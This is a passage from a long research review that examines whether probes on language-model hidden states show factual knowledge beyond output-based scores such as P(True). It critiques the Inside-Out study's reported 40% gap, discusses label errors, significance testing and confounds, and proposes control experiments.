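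The letters that stand for "correct" and "incorrect" in the P(True) prompt are another risk. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli tested five small models on logic problems, using 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order. With meaningful labels such as YES and NO, the logit margin usually separated valid from invalid conclusions about equally well across prompts. Its AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 for Phi-3.5, although it ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 for SmolLM2. The margin was less reliable with arbitrary letters. When "B" meant that the conclusion was supported and "A" that it was not, the AUC for one four-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 under one option order, because the model had almost perfectly reversed the two letters.

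Confusion that drastic can't have affected the whole main study, because P(True) beat the other external scores in all 12 comparisons. Milder confusion over the letters could still have lowered P(True)'s K. If a better prompt raised the external K from 0.64 to 0.74 and the probe stayed at 0.90, the gap would fall from 41% to 22%. Swapping the letters or replacing them with YES and NO would be an easy way to check, but no published rerun of the study has done either.

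### Four relations and three external scores

Gekhman and colleagues chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, which leaves room for a large gap. Easier relations may leave much less room. If the best external K for capital cities were 0.95, the relative gap could not exceed about 5%. The average over all 24 relations in the dataset might therefore be well below 40%, even if the probe scored higher on every one. With only four relations, a single one can also dominate the average. Gaps of 20%, 20%, 20% and 100% average 40%, but only 20% without the last one.

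The four relations also lean towards obscure subjects, where models may be least able to express what they have learned. *LUMOS* includes multiple-choice questions about entities that appear exactly once in a model's training data. For rare facts, its internal measure reaches 84% and the models' answers reach 54%. These percentages measure different things, so their difference can't be compared with a gap in K, but it suggests that the gap could be smaller for better-known facts.

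The study also uses three external scores to represent all possible ones, and adding more could narrow or reverse the gap but not widen it. The outputs may well contain information that these three miss. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities when models gave wrong or "unsure" answers. The correct answer was often among the most probable candidates, which is enough to earn credit on the paper's measure, Hits@k. But K requires the correct answer to outrank the wrong ones, which Hits@k doesn't show, so token probabilities would not necessarily beat P(True). The methods in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* agreed on as few as 7% of decisions, so one method's result is a poor guide to another's.

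Researchers could combine P(a|q), its length-normalised form and several versions of P(True) into one weighted score, and fit the weights on the same 2,000 questions that they use to train the probe. Like the probe, this score would learn from labelled answers, but it would use only output probabilities. The study did not include such a score.

### What a wrong label can do

Random labelling errors usually shrink the measured gap between two scores. Suppose a question has one correct answer and 200 wrong ones, and K is 1 for the probe and 0.6 for P(True). If the judge model also accepts an additional wrong answer, which both scores rank above 100 of the other 200, there are now 400 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The probe ranks the accepted answer higher in 300 of them and P(True) in 220, so the relative gap falls from 67% to 36%.

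But a judge's errors are unlikely to be random. It may wrongly accept a sister company that P(True) also ranks first. P(True) would then order 320 pairs correctly, giving it a K of 0.80 against the probe's 0.75 and reversing the gap on that question. This is most likely for manufacturers, where only about 91% of accepted answers were correct. Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe also led on the other three relations, so the manufacturer labels affect the size of the gap but not whether there is one.

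Such errors can turn a perfect K* into a failure, as in the Volvo example, or do the reverse if the judge wrongly accepts the only wrong answer that had ranked above a correct one. For spouses, the human check implies about 130 wrongly accepted answers across the three models, or roughly one for every ten questions. Several may belong to the same question, so they probably affect fewer than a tenth of the K* values.

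The human check found no correct answers among those the judge rejected, but it was too small to rule them out. If the judge wrongly rejected even one correct name, the model could appear never to have sampled a correct answer when it had. Relabeling the answers with a second judge would test for such errors, but no one has published such a test.

### What the significance test covers

The paired t-test that Gekhman and colleagues ran for each model and relation works on 50 differences in K, one for each subset of the questions. If their mean is *d* and their standard deviation is *s*, the test statistic is

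t = *d* / (*s* / √50)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level when *t* is above about 2.01 or below −2.01. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because a subset of hard questions tends to lower both scores and the subtraction removes much of that shared effect.

This test also sets the margin Δ, so Δ shrinks as the number of questions grows. If *s* were 0.15, a difference of 0.043 would be statistically significant. With ten times as many questions in the same 50 subsets, *s* would fall to about 0.047, and a difference of 0.013 would be enough. A significant gap could therefore still be too small to matter.

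The test doesn't account for variation in the prompts, labels, probe or sampled answers, and nobody has published how much K varies from one trained probe to the next. It is run separately within each relation, so it can't show whether the result extends to relations outside the study. It also treats questions as independent, although results for two questions about the same record label may be correlated.

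The 40% average does not reflect this uncertainty. If we treat the three models as a random sample, their gaps of 14%, 48% and 57% give a 95% confidence interval for the average from about −17% to 96%. This calculation is crude, since the models were not chosen at random and the t-interval is unreliable with three values, but it does show that the average is a poor predictor of another model's gap. Adding the 12.5% gap for Qwen3-32B would lower the average to 33%.

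### Replications and later versions

The Qwen3-32B experiment, which Gekhman and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, is the closest thing to a replication. It uses the same measure and general procedure but draws 200 samples instead of 1,000, so the candidates include fewer rare wrong answers. This alone could change K for every score, which is another reason not to attribute the smaller gap to the model's size.

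The researchers have released their code, but no outside group appears to have published a replication that computes K on the same kind of candidate sets and varies one choice at a time. *LUMOS* finds that the difference between its internal measure and the models' answers shrinks with scale, which fits the Qwen result. However, it tests OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions and does not compute K, so it cannot confirm or correct the 40% figure.

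### A sturdier way to report the gap

A better report would start with the absolute K of every score for each model and relation, so that readers could work out differences and ratios themselves. It would give each value, including those for P(True), both with and without the inserted answer.

Each difference also needs a confidence interval. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri and colleagues report that for their smallest model, the probe has an AUC of 0.964 and the logit margin 0.887, a difference of 0.076 with an interval from 0.057 to 0.096. They compute the interval by resampling whole groups of related problems 2,000 times, because problems with the same logical structure are not independent. For entity questions, the equivalent would be to resample facts, keeping all the wordings of a fact together and grouping facts that share an answer. Villuri and colleagues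 also choose the probe's layer separately within each training split, which changed their results by only about 0.001 but removes a possible source of optimistic bias.

To cover the remaining choices, researchers would need to train several probes on different random training pairs, try more than one P(True) prompt, and recompute the average with each relation left out in turn. The absolute values, the intervals over questions and the results without insertion need no new model runs, because researchers can calculate them from the study's existing scores. Testing several wordings would take much more computation, since each new wording requires new scores for every candidate.

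## What besides knowledge could raise the hidden-state score

More wordings and better intervals would measure the size of the gap more precisely, but they wouldn't show its cause. A probe trained on labelled answers uses whatever separates the labels. In *Inside-Out*, that might be information about who made a bus or married a king, but it might also be the way an answer is written, or a preference among the answers that a better prompt would have brought out in the output. Several groups published evidence for explanations of this kind in 2026. Most of it comes from tasks other than entity questions, so we also need to consider whether each explanation could change K at all.

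### The text of the answer

Information from the question alone can't raise K, but features of the answers could. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. For comparison, they made the same prediction from ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. The table gives the AUC of each method in a transfer test. The rows with AI judges are for a model with four billion parameters.

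| How the conclusions were labelled | Ten text features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges, strict standard | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two AI judges, lenient standard | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the text features did not improve prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone can spot without knowing the right answer. Keyword matching made the probe look better than it was, because labels based on an answer's words are easy to predict from anything that reflects those words. With the judges, the share of conclusions counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

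Villuri and colleagues did not test short entity names, which contain far fewer clues to whether an answer is correct. "BMW Group", for example, is as complete and well formed as "Volvo Buses". There is also some evidence against the explanation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used 202 features, made up of weighted word counts and the lengths of the question and answer, to predict whether a model's second answer would be correct. The AUC was only 0.585, and the features added nothing to a baseline built from the model's confidence and similar measures. The text-only classifiers described earlier also provide some evidence against it, since they did no better than chance on *Inside-Out*'s test questions. But they scored one pair of answers per question, whereas K covers the full list of candidates.

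The probe may have learned to prefer names written in Wikidata's form. Its positive training examples all match the gold answer exactly, so they use that form, whereas the high-temperature negative examples may contain extra words or odd spellings. A probe that had learned only this preference would gain on most test questions, because Gekhman and colleagues inserted the gold answer, again in Wikidata's form, for 64% of them. P(True) could not learn the same preference because it involves no training.

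A rough calculation shows how much this could be worth. Suppose a share *m* of the wrong candidates is badly formed, and a probe with no knowledge ranks every well-formed name above every badly formed one but otherwise guesses. The inserted answer beats all the badly formed candidates and half of the rest, so

K = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = 0.5 + *m*/2

If 40% of the wrong candidates were badly formed, K would be 0.70. Gemma's best external K must have been lower than that in at least one relation. The real share of badly formed candidates is probably below 40%, since models learn many names from Wikipedia, where names tend to have the same form as in Wikidata.

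Good form alone is much less able to make the probe rank an answer first. If 40% of 200 wrong candidates were badly formed, the inserted answer would still have to beat the other 120 by luck, which would happen less than 1% of the time. The probe ranked a never-sampled gold answer first in 9% of all questions, or about 14% of those with an inserted answer. For form alone to produce that 14%, about 97% of the wrong candidates would have to be badly formed. A lucky first place is more likely on questions with only a few candidates, but form still explains part of the gap in K better than it explains these cases.

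Gekhman and colleagues report no answer-only control, in which a probe sees the candidate answer without the question. Villuri and colleagues ran a similar control on a different task. They gave a model a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. A probe separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.962. The AUC was still 0.817 when they removed the premises and 0.828 when they substituted premises from another problem. Much of the probe's success therefore came from how plausible each conclusion sounded by itself.

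Results also differed widely between types of edit, which the averages don't show. When the edit negated the conclusion, a probe given no premises reached 0.933. When the edit swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, keeping the words the same, that probe reached only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for a probe given the premises. An answer-only control for entity questions would likewise need a separate result for each relation. Manufacturers and record labels recur across questions, so the name alone may help predict whether an answer is right, whereas spouses hardly recur.

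If the answer-only K were above 0.5, the excess could come from the model learning which answers are often correct, as well as from artefacts of spelling. For example, a large record label is the right answer more often than a small one, and a model may have learned this. But that is different from knowing who represents a particular musician, so it should not count towards the gap.

Another way to deal with the problem is to choose wrong answers that a probe cannot recognise without the question. Villuri and colleagues did this with a maze task, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.500, the chance level. The equivalent for entity questions is the test proposed earlier, which uses the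 gold answers to other questions as wrong candidates. Randomly chosen names would be too easy to reject, but names from the same country and period as the correct answer would be harder.

### A weak output score

The internal score may also look good because the external scores are poor. The researchers tested this directly on three sizes of Qwen3 in the experiment on premises and conclusions. The model had to answer YES or NO, so they could compare a probe with the logit margin between the two words. The last row, calculated from the others, is the probe's lead divided by the difference between the margin's AUC and a perfect 1.

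| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Lead as a share of the possible improvement | 67% | 48% | 40% |

The smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was 50%. Its margins were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but all were above zero, where the answer changes from NO to YES. On average, they were 4.6 standard deviations too high. Subtracting a single constant, fitted on other argument structures, from every margin raised accuracy to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples instead moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC hardly changed,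 from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials used for that comparison.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already in the output logits, obscured by a badly placed threshold. This is a serious objection to a study that compares a probe with a model's written answers, but it does not explain a gap in K, which depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting the same constant from every margin can turn a YES into a NO, but it does not change how the answers rank. The one exception is the rounding problem described earlier. If all of a model's margins are above about 6.2, P(True) rounds to exactly 1 for every candidate and they all tie.

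The comparison between the margin and the probe is more relevant because both AUCs depend only on order. The probe's lead shrank from 0.076 to 0.008, and the 95% interval for the largest model runs from almost zero to 0.019. If entity questions behaved the same way, a good verdict prompt on a larger model would capture nearly everything a probe does.

There are two reasons to doubt that they would. First, the decline is partly a ceiling effect. The larger models' margin was already close to perfect, so the probe had little room to improve on it, and its lead fell much less when measured as a share of the possible improvement. Second, the maze results suggest that the lead depends on how well the model can do the task. On paths of two or three moves, which the smallest model could partly follow, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's 0.704, a relative gap of 20%. On longer paths both were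 near chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. Questions about obscure entities resemble the short paths more than the logic problems, because the models have some ability to answer them but not much. A gap could therefore persist on these questions even when it has nearly closed on an easier task.

P(True) also gives the model no chance to reason. When Villuri and colleagues allowed the smallest Qwen3 up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% that the probe reached without reasoning. A verdict given after reasoning is still an output, so a score based on it would be external. Reasoning may help less with a record label than with a logic problem, where the model can work out the answer step by step. It would also take a lot of compute, because 200 candidates for each of Gemma's 1,735 test questions would require almost 350,000 separate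 chains of reasoning.

### The model's own preference

A probe trained to recognise correct answers may instead be detecting which answers the model favours. Yu and colleagues argue this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. Their central quantity is answer mass, the total probability that a model gives to an answer over all the ways of expressing it. They propose that the hidden state at the end of an answer reflects the answer's mass relative to other answers to the same question, along a direction that is the same for all questions.

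On multiple-choice questions, they measured answer mass from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options. They then trained probes on two sets of answer pairs. In both sets, each pair had a correct and an incorrect answer, and the probe had to score the correct one higher.

- In the aligned set, the correct answer had much more mass than the incorrect one.
- In the conflicting set, the incorrect answer had much more mass.

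If the probes had learned correctness, the two sets should have produced similar results. They did not. Yu and colleagues tested four models on three datasets, covering science questions, social bias and safety. In all 12 combinations, the probe trained on aligned pairs chose the right answer more often than mean log-probability did, and the probe trained on conflicting pairs chose it less often. (Mean log-probability ranks answers exactly as length-normalised P(a|q) does.)

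In one test, the researchers trained a probe only on incorrect answers. For each of 100 questions, they trained it to score the incorrect answer with the highest mass above the one with the lowest. They then had the probe choose among all four options on 1,165 new questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

| Model | Correct choices by mean log-probability | Correct choices by the wrong-only probe |
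|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

A probe can thus pick correct answers better than an output score does, even if it was never trained on answers labelled as correct. The improvement was smaller on the safety questions, between 5 and 15 percentage points.

Each training pair in *Inside-Out* sets the model's greedy answer against a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. In nearly every pair, then, the correct answer seems to be the one the model prefers, so training would not teach the probe to distinguish correctness from the model's preference. This is inferred from the procedure, since nobody has published the answer masses of those pairs.

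Gekhman and colleagues' best evidence that their probe didn't just learn the model's probability of generating each answer is that it sometimes ranked the gold answer first when the model had never sampled it. If an answer doesn't appear under any name in 1,000 samples, the model's total probability of generating it is very likely below 0.3%. Some of the wrong candidates must have had far higher probabilities, so a probe that had learned to reproduce those probabilities would have ranked the gold answer near the bottom.

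That rules out generation probability as a full explanation of the probe's ranking, but the probe could still be tracking which option the model would pick from a list. Yu and colleagues measured answer mass on the option letters, with all the options in view, so their wrong-only probes learned this kind of preference. A model may pick a name from a list even if it hardly ever writes that name unprompted, as with the Oasis questions described earlier. The mean log-probability in the table measures how readily the model writes each option, so the probes' large lead over it partly reflects the familiar advantage of recognising an answer over generating one. It would be fairer to compare the probes with the model's own choice of letter.

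If the *Inside-Out* probe detects a preference that the model would also show when choosing from a list, the knowledge is not hidden by the study's own definition, because an external score exists that captures it too. A verdict prompt that showed several candidates at once, as Kadavath and colleagues' did, might narrow the gap between the internal and external scores.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) provides closer evidence on short names. Lu tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on film questions whose answers are actors' names. For each question, Lu took one correct and one incorrect answer that the model had sampled, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The model's verdict was usually right, but Lu concentrated on cases where it was confidently wrong, comparing correct answers that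 the model rejected with incorrect answers that it endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, while a probe that detects the model's verdict should rank them lower.

One of Lu's tests uses labels much as *Inside-Out* does. Lu took the difference in hidden state between the correct and incorrect answers to each question, averaged these differences without using the model's verdicts, and scored new answers along the resulting direction. When Lu tested directions from the film questions on mathematics, and the reverse, the scores followed the model's verdict in all eight comparisons. In a related pattern, the part of the hidden state tied to the verdict carried over between domains, while the part tied to correctness did not. This pattern remained after controlling for the answer's likelihood and length.

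Despite these results, the hidden states may still contain information about correctness. Lu models the hidden state as a sum of parts, one that varies with correctness and another that varies with the verdict. On the disagreements, these two parts have opposite effects on the score, so the ranking shows only which of them is larger. The test also applies a direction learned in one domain to another, and probes often lose accuracy on new datasets for other reasons. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, train and test on the same four relations.

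The *Inside-Out* probe had a higher K than P(True) in all 12 comparisons, so it must have ordered some pairs correctly that P(True) got wrong. A probe that merely reproduced the model's verdict would have had the same K as P(True). Either the probe detects something about correctness that the verdict misses, or P(True) under a single prompt is a noisy measure of a verdict that can be read more accurately from the hidden states. Averaging P(True) over several prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the average had as high a K as the probe, noise would be the better explanation.

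In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%, which confirms that a model's preference is easy to find in its hidden states. But the first probe was consistently right more often than the model itself, so it cannot have been simply predicting the model's choice.

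Researchers could test this explanation on entity questions by training a probe only on incorrect answers from *Inside-Out*'s candidates. Each training pair would contain a name that the model sampled often and one that it sampled rarely, and the probe would learn to prefer the first. Researchers would then compute K on the test questions as before. If this probe scored nearly as high as the original, most of the original's success would come from the model's preference for certain answers.

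Researchers could also train the probe on conflicting pairs, in which the correct name is the rarer one. The models in *Inside-Out* sampled at least one correct answer for 44% of test questions but gave one under greedy decoding for only 21%, so perhaps a quarter of all questions could supply such a pair. The study's training rule excludes these questions because the model may not know the answer. A low K after training on them would be ambiguous, but a high K would be good evidence that the probe tracks correctness. On grade-school mathematics, where Yu and colleagues let a smaller Qwen model write out its reasoning, training on conflicting pairs hurt the probe much less than one might expect. It picked a correct solution for 70.7% of questions, compared with 78.7% for the probe trained on aligned pairs.

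### How hard the question is

Probes can also predict success by detecting that a question is easy, which may be possible from the hidden states of any model that processes it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe to predict from its hidden state at the end of the question whether its answer would be correct. They then trained other probes to make the same prediction from the hidden states of the other two models and of a model built to represent text for search.

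On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage in predicting its success. On factual questions, another model's states predicted success about as well for two of the three models. Gemma's own states were slightly better than the other models' states at predicting Gemma's success, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general.

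Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage in predicting a model's success from its own states. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Llama's states could predict Gemma's success by predicting Llama's. The researchers therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states had a statistically significant advantage on these questions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics.

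The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the best other model's AUC and a perfect 1, not a difference in AUC or a relative gap of the kind reported for K. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034 in AUC, or 6.8% of that distance. From these figures, the best other model's AUC was about 0.50 and Gemma's was about 0.53. Even the model's own states, when averaged over layers, did little better than chance on the questions that could reveal this kind of private knowledge.

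Much of what these probes detect is how familiar the subject is. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran the model on those, and trained new probes. On the three factual datasets, the new probes achieved 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance.

These probes use only the question, so each would give every candidate answer to that question the same score. Question difficulty can therefore raise an AUC pooled over many questions, but it cannot explain the gap in K.

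Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a probe both across questions and between answers to the same question. The 2.6-billion-parameter model, which runs its layers four times for each token, solved synthetic logic problems. Kirin trained the probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. Across 1,164 questions, the model's confidence and a few simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. The probe still scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 64% to 84%.

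Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to make the same prediction from the text alone, and it did about as well as the probe, both across questions and within individual questions. So even a signal that remains after controlling for question difficulty may be detectable from the text. Entity names provide much less text than 48 tokens of reasoning, but another language model can also use its own knowledge of the entities.

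For this reason, it would still be useful to repeat Ashuach and colleagues' experiment with the candidates included. Researchers could run Gemma's questions and candidates through Llama, train a probe on Llama's states, and compute K. A high K alone would be hard to interpret, because Llama may know the same facts. The informative questions are those where Llama's P(True) ranks the candidates badly. If a probe on Gemma's states did better on these questions than a probe on Llama's, the difference would have to come from something particular to Gemma.

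### Controls that would separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have published the following controls for the candidate sets in *Inside-Out*. Most can reuse its questions, candidates and labels, but need new hidden states or verdicts. The controls for answer text and preference matter most, because answer text and preference can each change how two answers to the same question are ranked. Every comparison would use K, calculated with and without the inserted gold answers.

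| Control | What to do | Result that would count against hidden knowledge | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Run the model on each candidate without the question, and train a new probe on those states | K close to that of the original probe | K close to 0.5 |
| Shuffled question | Attach each candidate to a question about a different subject, keep the original labels, and apply the original probe | K well above 0.5 | K close to 0.5 |
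| Another model's states | Train a probe on a second model's states for the same questions and candidates | The second model's probe does as well, even where that model's own P(True) fails | The first model's probe leads where the second model's P(True) fails |
| Logit margin | Save unrounded margins from several prompts, including YES/NO, swapped letters and candidates shown side by side | The best margin, or an average of them, matches the probe | The probe keeps its lead over all of them |
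| Wrong-only training | Train a probe on pairs of incorrect answers, labelled by which one the model samples more often | K close to that of the original probe | K well below that of the original probe |

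## Other hidden-state measurements on trivia and entity questions

Until someone runs those controls, the best check on *Inside-Out* is other work that compares hidden states with outputs on factual questions. None of the studies below computes K. Some measure how often a method's first choice is right, and others include only questions the model got wrong, so their figures aren't directly comparable to the 40%.

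### Picking one answer from thirty

*LLMs Know More than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025), which shares five authors with *Inside-Out*, reports a smaller version of that paper's selection test. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and had a probe choose one. They compared the probe's choice with the greedy answer, a random one of the 30, and the most frequent one. One of their question sets was TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia and quiz-league websites.

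For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe chose correctly on 71% of the TriviaQA questions, compared with 67% for the best other method, a relative gain of 6%. The probe in *Inside-Out* had almost the same relative gain over the best alternative when it chose among 1,000 samples, although those questions were much harder for the models. For base models, Orgad and colleagues found almost no overall gain on TriviaQA.

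They also sorted the questions by the pattern of the model's 30 answers. On some questions, Mistral mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Greedy decoding was right on 11% of these questions, a random pick from the 30 answers on 15%, the most frequent answer on none, and the probe's pick on 53%.

If random choice succeeds 15% of the time, four or five of the 30 samples are correct on average. The probe found one of them on more than half of the questions, so it must have used something other than frequency. But the comparison with the most frequent answer favors the probe, because the mostly-wrong group includes only questions where that answer is wrong. On questions where the model mostly repeats the right answer, the most frequent answer is always correct, so a probe can only match it or do worse. Unless the probe did worse than the most frequent answer on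 other questions, its overall gain of four points implies that the mostly-wrong group made up roughly a tenth of all questions at most.

None of the three alternatives has the model judge its own answers. P(True), which does, was the best external score in *Inside-Out*, so a comparison without it probably overstates how well the probe does relative to external scores.

### Common facts and rare ones

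*LUMOS* tests OLMo 2 models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public, and reports a gap that narrows with scale. This conclusion is based on ranks, because the probe score and the models' accuracy can't be compared directly. The researchers rank 48 conditions on each measure, one for each combination of three model sizes, four question sets and four prompt styles. With a plain prompt, web facts from the training data ranked 5th on the probe score and 23rd on accuracy for the 7B model, 6th and 19th for the 13B model, and 15th and 5th for the 32B model.

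Ranks can't show whether models know more than they express overall. Both measures rank the same 48 conditions, so if one condition ranks higher on the probe score than on accuracy, another must rank lower. Accuracy on these web facts rose from 70% to 80% between the smallest and largest models, while the average probe score fell from 83% to 78%. These changes are enough to reverse the ranks, but the average probe score depends on calibration, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the largest model encodes less.

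The same paper contains a better comparison, which it emphasizes less. Following Azaria and Mitchell's method, it trains a classifier on hidden states, scores each question with each of its four options, and counts the highest-scoring option as the classifier's answer. This gives an accuracy that can be compared with that of the model's written answers, which is averaged over one greedy answer and ten sampled ones. Guessing would give 25%.

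| Questions about | Method | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common entities | Classifier | 90.8% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| | Written answers, plain prompt | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| | Written answers, five examples | 88.8% | 85.8% | 92.1% |
| Entities that occur once in training | Classifier | 75.7% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| | Written answers, plain prompt | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| | Written answers, five examples | 63.3% | 64.3% | 67.7% |
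| Events after training | Classifier | 52.9% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| | Written answers, plain prompt | 32.9% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| | Written answers, five examples | 36.6% | 35.1% | 42.5% |

With five worked examples in the prompt, the classifier's lead on rare entities barely changes with scale, at 12 percentage points for the 7B model, 13 for 13B and 12 for 32B. With a plain prompt, the lead falls from 22 points to 17 and then 11. The smallest model gained most from the examples, so much of the apparent effect of scale probably came from that model's trouble with the plain prompt. On common entities, the lead never exceeds six points under either prompt.

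The last three rows cover events after the cutoff date, so the models could not have learned these facts. The researchers also removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without options. The classifier still chose the right option about half the time, and beat the written answers by 12 to 20 points. It may have detected which option sounded most plausible, or some habit of the question writer. The same cues could explain part of its lead on rare entities.

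This objection has limits. On a second set of recent questions, from RealTime QA, the classifier did not consistently beat the written answers, and at 13B it scored ten points lower. Removing questions that the models could answer also exaggerates the gap, because it lowers the written score more than the classifier's. A text-only classifier on the same options would be a simple test of how much the options reveal about the correct answer.

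Accuracy with four options only loosely limits K. If the right option ranks first, it beats all three wrong ones, and if it doesn't, it beats at most two. An accuracy of *p* therefore means that K is between *p* and (*p* + 2)/3. For the 7B model on rare entities, the classifier's K is between 0.76 and 0.92. If we treat the written accuracy under the plain prompt as the accuracy of a ranking, the corresponding K is between 0.54 and 0.85. The relative gap could then be anywhere from about −10% to 71%.

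### Questions the model gets wrong

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started from models' failures and checked whether the hidden states favoured the right answer anyway. They used 500 entity questions from the PopQA dataset and eight models of one to eight billion parameters. They counted a question as failed if the first token of the gold answer was not the top-scoring token at the output, ignoring punctuation and the like. They called a failure "readable" if, in the middle layers, the gold token outscored the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

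Their trained probe identified the correct answer in 27% to 31% of the failures, depending on the model. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as correct, did so in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected from guessing. Applying the model's own output step directly to the middle layers identified the correct answer in 23% to 42% of failures, and a corrected version of that method did so in 33% to 43%. The three methods all succeeded on the same failure in only 10% to 16% of cases. So there is a signal beyond chance, but which facts appear to be hidden depends largely on the method.

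These percentages don't measure the gap between an internal and an external score, because the researchers selected only questions on which the output fails. The test at the output was also harder. There, the gold token had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, including the model's preferred wrong answer, whereas in the middle layers it had to beat only eight decoys. A gold token ranked second at the output would count as a failure, even though it might outrank all eight decoys.

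Ruscio and Thompson tested whether readable failures are those where the model nearly gave the right answer. They edited the final hidden state to raise the gold token's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The edit put the gold token first in 83% to 92% of all failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. They also paired readable and unreadable failures with similar starting margins, using the model's own output step to decide which were readable. The readable ones recovered less often in all eight models.

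For some questions, one prompt format produced the right answer and another didn't, though the search found only 18 to 45 such pairs per model. Copying a late hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. A wider set of prompts would recover these facts without a probe.

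*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) also studied wrong answers, but ranked the same candidate answers by both hidden state and output. Rana tested four models with one to nine billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B, on 2,256 facts. These facts have only 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports.

The internal score in this study needs no labels for correctness. For each answer, Rana computed a centroid by averaging the hidden states of the training questions to which the model had given that answer, rightly or wrongly. For a new question, Rana ranked the candidates of the right kind by the distance between their centroids and the question's hidden state. For the output ranking, Rana used the probability of each candidate's first token.

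Rana then divided wrong answers into near misses and missing knowledge. In a near miss, the model failed the open question but chose the right answer from four options in at least three of four orderings. The table gives the AUC for using the right answer's rank to distinguish the two.

| Model | Hidden-state rank | Output rank | Confidence in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
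| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The output rank did better in three of the four models. Most of the hidden states' advantage over the model's confidence in its reply arose because confidence was a poor choice of output score. Comparing the hidden states with confidence alone would have overstated how much extra information they held.

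This AUC compares questions with each other, so it isn't K. The label "near miss" is based on the model's choice among options, which is itself an output, so the label may favour the output rank. The answers are also of the kind that Gekhman and colleagues excluded for being easy to guess. Where knowledge was missing, the right answer's centroid still had a median rank of 4 to 8, depending on the model. On a country question with 24 candidates, even 8th place would give a K of 16/23, or 0.70.

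Outputs compare less well with hidden states in Rana's other results. Late in the network, centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer in 61% to 75% of questions, 6 to 13 points more than each model's accuracy on open questions. This comparison favours the centroids, because they learned from correct labels and chose among at most 24 answers, while the model could reply with anything. The original centroids identified the model's own answer in 86% to 94% of cases, so the hidden states are a better guide to what the model will say than to the true answer.

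### When the model can see the options

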